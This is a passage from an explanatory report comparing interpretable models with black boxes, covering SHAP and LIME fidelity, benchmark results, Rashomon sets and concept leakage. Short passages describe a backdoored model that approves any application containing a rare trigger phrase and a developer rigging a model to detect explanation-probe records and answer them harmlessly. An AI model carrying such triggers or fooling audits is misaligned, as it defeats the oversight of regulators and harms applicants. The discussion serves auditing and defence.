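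They used 13 real datasets with between 270 and 8,192 records, and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They measured success in two ways. One was AUC, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, which applies only to the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The other measure compares the rebuilt predictions with the black box's own:

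R² = 1 − (average squared difference from the black box's predictions / variance of the black box's predictions)

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a predictor that always gives the black box's average.

| Predictor | AUC | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
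| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 | 0.71 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

The black box ranked about 17 more pairs correctly per thousand than the additive model. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP came within 5 pairs per thousand of the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an organisation can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown. They think this is evidence against Rudin's view but doesn't settle the debate.

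Their conclusion is fair if AUC is what matters, but the R² column shows that the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, and LIME's miss almost half. (LIME's R² rose to 0.76 after the researchers refitted the size of each curve, so part of its error is in scale.) AUC can hide such errors because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the black box gives two applicants risks of 20% and 40%, and the rebuilt version gives them 26% and 30%. The order is the same, but a bank that refuses loans at 25% would approve the first applicant using the black box and refuse her using the rebuilt version.

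Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage in AUC to interactions between features, which separate curves for each feature can't show. A bank that chose the black box for its extra accuracy would therefore get curves that leave out the source of that accuracy. The additive model in the study had no pair terms, so an EBM with pair terms might have closed some of the gap and shown the interactions.

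As a control, the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve. R² fell from 0.80 to −0.42, far worse than always guessing the average, so the test result does depend on what the explanation contains. They also deliberately damaged explanations to check whether popular quality measures would detect it. Two measures that favour explanations concentrated on few features scored the intact explanation higher than the damaged one only about a third of the time. An organisation that chooses explanations because they are concise could easily choose worse ones.

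The study is more informative about what an administrator could learn from SHAP graphs than about the explanation of a single refusal. Its curves average over many people, while a loan officer sees one applicant's SHAP values, which add up exactly to the prediction for that applicant. But that exact sum is weak evidence that the individual values are right. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a predictor built only from the sums would give the same results even if the individual contributions were all invented, as long as the totals stayed the same.

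The study also excluded datasets in which more than 60% of the columns were yes-or-no features, including a standard credit dataset, and another dataset on which partial dependence had failed badly for one model. The results may not apply to data like the loan table, where every line is a yes-or-no question.

### When the explainer has something to gain

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck et al., 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants the detector's explanations to be as helpful as possible. But a bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to challenge.

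A bank often has many possible explanations of a model's prediction to choose from. Suppose a model gives a 50% risk to anyone with both a late bill and a short credit history, and 10% to everyone else. To explain the prediction for an applicant who has both, SHAP has to compare her with other people, and the bank chooses them.

| Comparison group | Average risk | Late bill | Short history | Her risk |
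|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | +20 | +20 | 50% |
| Short history only | 10% | +40 | 0 | 50% |
| Late bill only | 10% | 0 | +40 | 50% |

All three rows are correct SHAP explanations of the same decision. A bank worried about a complaint that it penalises young people, who tend to have short histories, can compare the applicant with other people who have short histories and blame the late bill alone. She can't tell, because the bank hasn't had to show her the model. Advocates of post-hoc explanations count this secrecy as an advantage, since companies can explain decisions without publishing their models.

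Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanation doesn't help much. At best, an examiner can test whether it is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to the model to do more would usually be better off testing the decisions directly. They conclude that if society doesn't want to leave companies this much discretion, it has to forbid black boxes for the purpose and favour interpretable or otherwise restricted models.

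A dishonest developer can also cheat outright. SHAP and LIME rely on artificial records that often look unlike any real applicant, so the developer can add a component that detects these records and gives them harmless answers, while real applicants get discriminatory ones. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, recommend keeping unrealistic records out of the SHAP calculation, and note that every technology can fail. That reply is reasonable for a hospital checking its own software, but less reassuring to an applicant when the bank does the calculation.

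Explanation methods can also disagree even when everyone is honest, because each one measures something slightly different. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations, but an average of conflicting explanations isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

Readable models avoid some of these problems. If the bank publishes the rule "high risk if both are true", the applicant can see that both facts mattered, whichever one the bank prefers to emphasize. There is still no single answer to which was the main reason. The bank also keeps some discretion in choosing the model, because many readable models may be about equally accurate and it can publish the one that looks most innocent. It could also publish one model and use another, but an authority can detect this by recalculating past decisions with the published model.

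### Judging a model by its results

The main argument for relying on tests comes from medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without understanding its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

Convincing theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early. On this view, people who reject an accurate model because they can't follow it are repeating medicine's mistake of trusting a convincing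 theory over evidence. A readable model may encourage this mistake if people take its associations for causes.

Advocates of testing would treat a model like a drug. Developers would state exactly what it is for, test it on data from several places, compare it with current practice in a trial, and keep checking it after release. Hospitals would use it only for purposes for which it had passed these tests.

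One such trial, MASAI in Sweden, randomly assigned women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara is a convolutional neural network, which makes it a black box. It scored each mammogram, sent those with the highest risk to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists interpret the images.

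*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with Transpara found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Transpara also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Measuring these outcomes did not require anyone to understand the network's calculations, and studying the calculations could not have revealed the outcomes.

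However, a trial result applies to the system that researchers tested, and software changes more easily than aspirin does. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian records. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. That is probably an improvement, but hospitals using version 2.1 are relying on a system that MASAI didn't test.

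Some advocates of testing also think explanations can do harm. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three think these methods can help people examine a model as a whole but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, so she relies on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's concern that people trust explainable systems more even when those systems are less accurate.

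Cinà and colleagues reply that the kidney problem mostly affects images. Body mass index and blood glucose in a patient's records have clear meanings, so a doctor may notice when the model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless. But Ghassemi and colleagues also object that knowing how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the answer is right, and this applies to readable models too. Even a doctor who adds up a patient's points correctly needs results from testing the model to know how much risk the total represents.

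### What tests miss

Tests on past records can show how often a model is wrong, and for whom, if there are enough records. If a model makes no serious mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, you can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. With 30,000 cases, that is 1 in 10,000. But if the cases are patients and only 50 of them were pregnant, the rate for pregnant patients could still be almost 6%. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones.

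Using the pneumonia model for admissions would have been a mistake, as advocates of testing say, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. But a trial of admissions would have revealed the danger only after the hospital had sent asthma patients home, whereas Caruana's graph showed it in advance. A careful researcher could also have anticipated trouble without seeing inside any model, by asking whether the hospital's use of the predictions would change the care that had produced the data. But she wouldn't have known to look at asthma.

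Monitoring a model in use can reveal changes that earlier tests couldn't have detected, but it requires knowing whether the model's predictions were right. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects some group, the bank's records won't show it unless the bank lends to a few of them anyway.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add that ordinary tests detect failures but don't show where they come from or how to fix them. They also doubt that tests alone can find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a model that approves any application containing a certain rare phrase can pass every test that doesn't include the phrase. A points table would have to list the phrase on its own line, where a reviewer could see it.

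Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between testing models and understanding them. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, so it makes sense to find and discard implausible models first. Although they defend explanation methods in general, they recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible.

Readable models need the same tests. The loan table doesn't show whether a late bill signals the same risk in a recession, or whether loan officers will ignore the score. But a reader can look for lines that would be dangerous in untested conditions, if she thinks of those conditions.

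The two sides disagree on four questions:

1. How much accuracy does an organisation lose by choosing a readable model? Rudin expects little or no loss on most tabular data, and Ribeiro and colleagues expect a serious one on many tasks.
2. How truthful is what people see? A post-hoc explanation can misrepresent a black box, but the graphs and concept names of a readable model might mislead people too.
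3. Do operators and administrators catch more mistakes when they can read the model, or do they just become more confident in it?
4. What can an authority learn from reading a model that it couldn't learn from past decisions, test results and the right to run the model on cases of its own?

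## Does an interpretable model predict less accurately?

On tabular data, the best interpretable models usually predict somewhat less accurately than the best black boxes. The gap is often small when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a borrower defaults, and can be larger when the outcome is a quantity. It has grown since Rudin argued in 2018 that interpretable models are rarely less accurate, because a new kind of neural network now predicts better than the models she compared them with. Her claim was about tabular data, so the loss of accuracy in interpretable language models such as Steerling isn't evidence against it.

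### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can make almost any model look good by tuning it more carefully than its rivals. IGANN's developers found that their model, an additive model built from neural networks, could beat EBMs, especially on small datasets. But they had set the number of pair terms in the EBMs to zero. When Billa and colleagues allowed pair terms, the EBMs often did better than IGANN.

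The result of a single test also depends a lot on chance. If a model is right on 80% of 500 test cases, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance. Careful researchers repeatedly split the data into training and test sets and average the results.

The way researchers report the gap can also make it look larger than it is. A model could win on 45 of 50 datasets by only a tenth of a percentage point, a difference a bank would hardly notice. Reporting the relative reduction in error can exaggerate the gap too. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the black boxes' error, defined as 1 − AUC, was 17% lower than the additive model's (0.083 against 0.100), but they ranked only 17 more pairs per thousand correctly.

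### Comparing readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned the models extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. According to Billa and colleagues, EBMs and IGANN best combined accuracy and interpretability among the additive models.

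"No strict trade-off" means only that a more readable model isn't always less accurate. The best black box may still be more accurate than the best readable model, and 20 datasets are too few to rule out a small average gap.

Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, but compared interpretable methods only with each other. They tested 16 methods on 216 datasets, 137 for predicting quantities (regression) and 79 for predicting yes-or-no outcomes (classification). They counted four of the methods twice because those methods can do both.

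EBMs ranked first in regression, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and then by IGANN and a linear model with added squares and products of features. Single trees and plain linear models did worse. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because the software kept its formulas too short to capture finer patterns.

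In classification, EBMs had a slight lead, but Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among most of the other methods. They also couldn't predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, number of features or balance between yes and no cases. A bank that wants to predict defaults therefore has to try several methods. It may well find that a small tree or a logistic regression does about as well as an EBM, and can then choose whichever its staff find easiest to read.

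GOSDT, an optimal-tree program that Rudin helped develop, took about 100 times as long to train its trees as an ordinary greedy method. Its trees were much smaller, but the greedy ones were slightly more accurate. This supports the claim that a better search makes trees easier to read, but not the hope that it also makes them more accurate, at least within the study's five-minute limit on final training.

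### TabArena: EBMs against black boxes

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that includes both EBMs and black boxes. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 after removing duplicates, very small datasets, data that weren't originally tables, and tasks that nobody would face in practice. For most models they tried the default settings and 200 random ones, and they tested each model on 9 to 30 splits of every dataset. They also averaged the predictions of several tuned versions of each model, which usually improves accuracy.

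The comparison was fair to EBMs. Their developers helped choose the range of settings, and the software accidentally let EBMs run past the one-hour time limit, which slightly improved their results. But the best EBM result comes from averaging EBMs with different settings, and that average is harder to read than a single EBM.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by beating other models on a dataset, and gains more for beating a highly rated one. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

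expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard as it stood on 10 June 2026. The formula gives the win rates in the last column.

| Model | Type | Elo | How often an EBM should beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1673 | 9% |
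| RealMLP | Neural network | 1513 | 20% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 | 28% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1417 | 30% |
| **EBM** | **Additive model** | **1272** | **–** |
| Random forest | Many trees, averaged | 1171 | 64% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 962 | 86% |

The EBM beats the random forest, a black box, so these results are consistent with Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion that there is no strict trade-off. But the EBM clearly loses to the top of the table, which is the relevant comparison for an organisation that wants the most accurate model. The gap between the EBM and LightGBM is larger than the uncertainty in the ratings, which is roughly 30 to 100 points.

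Elo counts wins and ignores their size. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report what they call improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error

In the 2025 results, it averaged 14.4% for EBMs, 8.3% for LightGBM, 7.6% for CatBoost and 6.4% for RealMLP. If the best model on a dataset had an AUC of 0.900, these averages would correspond to an AUC of about 0.891 for LightGBM and 0.883 for the EBM, so LightGBM would rank about 8 more pairs per thousand correctly than the EBM. Using one setting instead of averaging over several raised the EBMs' figure only to 15.0%, so a bank would lose little accuracy by using a single setting, which is more readable.

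These results don't quite test Rudin's claim, which was about well-prepared data. Erickson and colleagues used the datasets as they found them and acknowledge that better preparation could change the ranking. A leaderboard also can't measure how much a readable model helps people fix the data, as the logistic regression did in Rudin's power-grid project.

### Where EBMs lose accuracy

EBMs combine at most two features in each term, so their sum of curves and heat maps can only approximate a joint effect of three or more features. One example is the noise from an aircraft wing, which depends jointly on the frequency of the sound, the angle of the wing and the thickness of the layer of slow air along its surface.

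Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, built MJBoost, which can combine more than two features at a time and measure how much these larger combinations contribute to its predictions. On 35 regression tasks, it had significantly lower error than EBMs on 21 and higher error on 2, and its typical error was 29% lower on average. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the two models did about equally well.

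The 29% probably overstates how much accuracy a model loses by combining at most two features at a time. Cheon and colleagues used EBMs with their default settings, while MJBoost automatically tuned some of its settings on held-out training records. MJBoost also fits smooth curves where an EBM fits steps, which may help on some tasks regardless of how many features it combines.

They also found that single features and pairs explained 99.2% of the variation in MJBoost's predictions on the median task. The difference in error can still be large. If an EBM leaves 1.6% of the variation in an outcome unexplained, and larger combinations of features could explain half of that, adding them would cut the typical error by 29% (1 − √0.5). Explaining that extra 0.8% matters on a task where the inputs almost determine the outcome, but it would be negligible in predicting loan defaults, which are much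 noisier. The difference between regression and classification therefore fits the theory that complex models can improve accuracy only slightly on noisy problems.

### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for tabular data when Rudin made her argument. Like EBMs, they learn only from a bank's own records, whereas a tabular foundation model is first pretrained on other tables.

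The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its first version handled only about 1,000 rows. The second, published in 2025, beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks with up to 10,000 rows, and the one described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) can use a million. Prior Labs trains these networks entirely on artificial tables. To score an applicant, a bank gives TabPFN-3 its table of past borrowers, with their outcomes, and the applicant's row. The network then works in four steps:

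1. It processes each column to take account of how that feature's values are distributed.
2. It condenses each row into a single list of numbers.
3. It compares the applicant's list with the lists for past borrowers.
4. It averages the past borrowers' outcomes, giving the most weight to those it treats as most similar.

The last step resembles the k-nearest-neighbours method, which Billa and colleagues count as interpretable. But a network with 53 million parameters determines which borrowers are similar, and nobody can follow how it does so. By default, the software also averages eight such predictions, each from a differently processed copy of the table.

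Many of the published results come from the companies and researchers who develop these models, but outsiders can check them cheaply. Machine Learning Times' *Tabular LLMs* (2026) describes an independent test of TabICLv2, a foundation model that anyone can download, on one split of each TabArena dataset. The model reached an Elo rating of 1559, compared with 1575 in the official results for the same splits, and the test cost just over $2.

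The newest models have moved further ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) rates that model at 1866 and TabPFN-3 at 1631, a gap at which TabPFN-3.5 should win about 79% of comparisons between the two. But a model can win most comparisons by small margins, and TabPFN-3.5's average improvability of 7.0%, against 11.0% for TabPFN-3, means that its error was only about 4% lower.

Adding this gap to the one in the June table suggests that EBMs now trail TabPFN-3.5 by more than 600 points and would lose about 97% of comparisons with it. This estimate is rough because ratings shift when new models join the leaderboard. The gap in error between EBMs and the best model on each dataset must also have widened since 2025, because each new record lowers the best error while the EBMs' error stays the same.

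### Later records, new places and large tables

TabArena includes only tasks for which a random split into training and test records makes sense. Such a split is reasonable for an investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions. But a bank that will use a model on next year's applicants should train it on older records and test it on newer ones, and a hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere should know how well the model predicts in hospitals that contributed no training data.

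In June, *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such tests. It compares 11 models on 142 datasets selected from 1,128. Foundation models did best on small datasets and on random splits, and with up to 100,000 rows they remained competitive on test records from a later period. But tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger datasets and on test records from new groups, such as other hospitals.

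Some of the weakness on large datasets comes from the scoring. Two of the three foundation models didn't run on datasets with more than 100,000 rows, so Purucker and colleagues gave them the score of an untuned random forest on those datasets. The evidence for the weakness with new groups is more convincing, partly because some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which had no incentive to find it.

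TabPFN-3.5 has since reduced these gaps. Prior Labs ranks it first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned conventional neural networks still do best on large tables and on test records that are later than the training data or come from groups not in it. Many of the datasets with later test records are also large. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 at least matches the best conventional models on both kinds of test records.

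BeyondArena didn't include EBMs, so it can't show whether they lose more or less accuracy than black boxes in these conditions. Billa and colleagues tested something similar by changing which outcomes appeared in the training data. In regression, for example, they trained the models without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested them on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN were still more accurate than the other interpretable methods. The 400-point gap between EBMs and TabPFN-3 therefore may not apply to a bank's data on several million loans.

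### Foundation models with a readable last step

Two groups tried in 2026 to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making the final calculation readable.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, which builds a new linear formula for each applicant. It runs TabICLv2 on the training records, hiding each person's own outcome, and fits one linear model to the resulting probabilities. For a new applicant, it finds the past borrowers whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the applicant's and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. It then adds the two models' weights to get the applicant's formula.

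Suppose an applicant has missed two payments and the average borrower has missed 0.5, a difference of 1.5. The shared model adds 6 percentage points of risk per missed payment, and the correction for this applicant adds another 4, so her missed payments contribute 1.5 × 10 = 15 points. For another applicant with two missed payments, the correction might be −2, and the contribution would be 1.5 × 4 = 6 points.

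The contributions add up to each person's score, apart from a final adjustment that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Over 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266. If that holds up, a formula that a loan officer can check by hand keeps most of a foundation model's advantage.

But she can't see why one applicant gets 10 points per missed payment and the other gets 4. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how features influence the choice of similar borrowers or the fitted weights. An administrator also has no fixed set of curves to review, since every applicant has a different formula. If TabICLv2 had learned something like the asthma pattern, the pattern could affect the weights for only some patients, and the administrator would have to look for it across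 thousands of formulas.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make past cases visible instead of weights. Their method, KernelICL, replaces a foundation model's last layer with a plain weighted average:

predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if that past borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. If three borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the risk is 70%. On 55 datasets, KernelICL was about as accurate as existing foundation models.

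A loan officer can look up the three borrowers and decide whether they are good precedents, but she couldn't do this if the weights were spread over 5,000 borrowers. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread with perplexity, roughly the number of past cases that a prediction relies on. In the example it is 2.8, slightly below 3 because the weights are unequal. Developers can adjust the method to concentrate the weights on fewer cases, but that may reduce accuracy.

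KernelICL doesn't show why it treats two cases as similar. Its weights depend on distances between lists of numbers the network produces, so two borrowers can be close together for reasons that nobody would accept in a loan decision. The officer may notice that a precedent looks odd, but she can't find out why the network chose it.

Like Steerling, both methods have a readable last step on top of a network that people can't follow. They are better for checking one prediction than for learning how a model will behave in general. An EBM's fixed graphs are most useful for learning that general behavior.

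### Pricing the difference for one bank

The accuracy gap between an EBM and a foundation model on a bank's own loans may differ from the average over 51 datasets. The bank can measure its own gap by training both models on older loans, tuning them with equal care, and testing them on last year's loans.

Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans last year and 600 borrowers defaulted. Each default costs the bank $8,000 on average, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it $600 in lost profit.

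| | EBM | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters the model would have approved | 260 | 245 |
| Good borrowers it would have refused | 900 | 880 |
| Cost of the defaults | $2,080,000 | $1,960,000 |
| Cost of the refusals | $540,000 | $528,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,620,000** | **$2,488,000** |

The foundation model would have saved $132,000. The bank can compare that with the extra cost of running it, explaining its decisions and checking it for problems. If the bank made 500 loans a year, the saving would be about $6,600 at the same rates, which might not cover the cost of one review.

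The saving may also be partly luck. Suppose the foundation model caught 55 defaulters that the EBM missed, and missed 40 that the EBM caught. The difference is 15, with a margin of error of about 2 × √(55 + 40), or 19, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 in the EBM's favour to 34 in the foundation model's. Defaults account for most of the saving, so the bank should repeat the test on several earlier years before paying for the more accurate model.

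The bank should also let its loan officers read the EBM before the final test. If they find that a data feed recorded missing incomes as zero, the bank can fix the records and retrain both models. The correction may help the foundation model as much as the EBM, so a bank can benefit from building a readable model even if it decides to use the foundation model.

The bank has no outcomes for people it refused, so this test can't show how either model would do on such applicants. The table also can't measure the danger of something like the asthma pattern, which makes a model look better on past records. A hospital would compare missed diagnoses with unnecessary treatments, and doctors and patients may disagree about how to weigh them.

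## Can the visible structure of a model mislead its reader?

A model's visible structure can mislead its reader even when the display is exact. An EBM's graphs, for example, match its predictions exactly, but a reader can still draw false conclusions from them about which features matter, what would happen if one of them changed, or whether the model treats men and women alike. In a concept bottleneck, a number may also represent something other than the concept it is labeled with.

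### Marking explanations against an answer key

Researchers usually can't tell how accurate an explanation of a black box is, because they have no right answer to compare it with. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) got around this by using an EBM, whose feature ranking anyone can calculate exactly. They checked how closely SHAP and LIME reproduced that ranking. Their September audit covers ten models that predict whether somebody has ever had a heart attack, based on 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey.

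They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of features at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the true order is age, smoking, weight, and an explanation ranks smoking ahead of age, two pairs are in the right order and one isn't, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

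| Explanation method | Model explained | Sample size | Tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, version for trees | XGBoost (boosted trees) | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |
| SHAP, version for any model | The EBM itself | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| SHAP, version for any model | The EBM itself | 500 | 0.870 | 93.5% |
| LIME | The EBM itself | Any | about 0.63 | 81% |

The XGBoost result is weak evidence against SHAP. XGBoost's predictions correlate with the EBM's at about 0.99, but two models can make nearly the same predictions and still rank their features differently. SHAP might therefore have described XGBoost perfectly and still scored 0.884.

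That excuse doesn't apply when SHAP and LIME explain the EBM itself. LIME did not improve with more samples, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. SHAP did much better, and part of its remaining shortfall may come from a difference in definition, since it splits the effect of a pair term between the two features. The test also looks at rankings over the whole survey, whereas LIME is meant to explain one case at a time.

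### Inputs that already contain the answer

Earlier studies of this survey often reported an AUC of about 0.89. All ten models in the audit reached that figure with all 39 features. Two of these features were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack, so these features partly contain the answer, which is called *target leakage*.

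When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, to between 0.840 and 0.844. The drop was nearly the same for logistic regression, boosted trees and foundation models, so the extra accuracy came from the features, not the type of model. The EBM's AUC was within 0.001 of that of the best model, a tabular foundation model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

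Some leakage probably remains. The survey asks whether people have *ever* had a heart attack, so a past heart attack may also have affected their answers about general health or recent checkups.

An exact graph of the angina feature would correctly show that the model relies on it heavily. A doctor might object that a screening tool is for people who don't yet know they have heart disease, but she could raise the same objection after reading only the column names. Testing on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records contain the same leak. Someone has to ask when each feature was recorded and retrain the model without the suspicious ones.

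### Three formulas with nearly the same predictions

Suppose a bank records each applicant's debts as reported by the applicant (a) and by a credit bureau (b). The two figures nearly always agree. Three models score the risk as 2a, a + b and 3a − b.

| Applicant | 2a | a + b | 3a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: a = 0.50, b = 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Hides debts: a = 0.20, b = 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

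Readers of the formula 2a will conclude that the bureau's debt figure, b, is irrelevant. Readers of a + b will conclude that b matters as much as the applicant's own figure, a, and readers of 3a − b will conclude that people with more debt at the bureau are safer borrowers. Each formula shows exactly what its model computes, but a test on typical applicants can't distinguish the models because a and b match. The scores differ greatly for the rare applicant who hides her debts, and 3a − b gives her the best of the three.

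The formula the bank gets depends on how it trains the model. A penalty on the number of features favours 2a. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours a + b, because its squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for 2a and 10 for 3a − b. An EBM's small training steps also tend to split the credit between correlated features.

Splitting the weight between two features can make both look unimportant. If income has a weight of 1.5 on the same scale, it ranks below debt in the model that uses 2a, but above both debt figures in the one that uses a + b. An administrator might also delete one debt column, see no loss of accuracy and decide that debts don't matter, when the model now relies on the other column.

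### When equally good models disagree

All three formulas have the form a + b + t(a − b), with t equal to 1, 0 and 2. Because a − b is nearly zero for most people, t hardly affects the predictions. A Rashomon set can therefore contain models with many different values of t.

Suppose a + b has the lowest average squared error, the two debt figures typically differ by 0.05, and the bank accepts any model whose error is at most 0.01 higher. Raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t adds t² × 0.05² to the error, so t can be anything from −2 to 2. The weights on the bureau's figure and the applicant's own figure can therefore each be anywhere from −1 to 3, as long as they add up to 2.

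One remedy is to report this range alongside the chosen model. A reader would learn that debts matter, but that the data are not enough to determine which record of debt matters more.

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, produced 92 versions of an EBM that predicts bicycle rentals, all with comparable accuracy. Some left out the day of the week, the wind speed or both. The versions also differed in the number of pair terms, in how finely the curves were divided, and in whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to be monotone. Depending on the settings, a manager could therefore see a detailed wind curve, a simple one or none. The researchers always kept the most predictive features, so the study doesn't show how much their ranking could change.

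Rosenberger and colleagues see this variety as a chance to give each user a model that suits them. In a bank, the loan officer and the administrator could then be reading graphs from different models, at most one of which made the decision.

A range taken from 92 models can easily be too narrow, and Rosenberger and colleagues call describing the full Rashomon set an open research problem. A range also does not explain an individual decision. If the bank uses 3a − b, the weight of −1 on b affected the applicant's score, however many other models give b a different weight.

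Retraining on new data is a weaker check. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues retrained their EBM on the 2023 survey, the new curves stayed within the error bars of the old ones. That is good evidence that the curves weren't accidents of one sample, but the same algorithm may split credit between correlated features the same way every time.

### Concept leakage

In the goldfinch network, "yellow breast" values of 0.91 and 0.94 both mean yes to a birdwatcher. Concept leakage occurs if the network learns to give 0.91 to one species and 0.94 to another, so that the value reveals the species as well as the colour.

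*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with networks that grade arthritis from knee X-rays, each using only one of ten concepts. A predictor that received the true value of the concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A network that had to estimate the concept from the X-ray should have done no better, but its error was only 0.44 to 0.50, so its concept value must have carried other information about the grade. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the part that estimates the concept separately, without the grades.

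Separate training doesn't always help. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in pictures of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always no. A second network, using only the first network's two outputs, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. The outputs reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helps to identify the digit. For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

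Leakage matters most when somebody corrects a concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a tumour sample, such as how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The network may learn to encode this in small shifts in the aggressiveness value. If a doctor then corrects that value, the correction also alters the information about spread, so the recommendation will change for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

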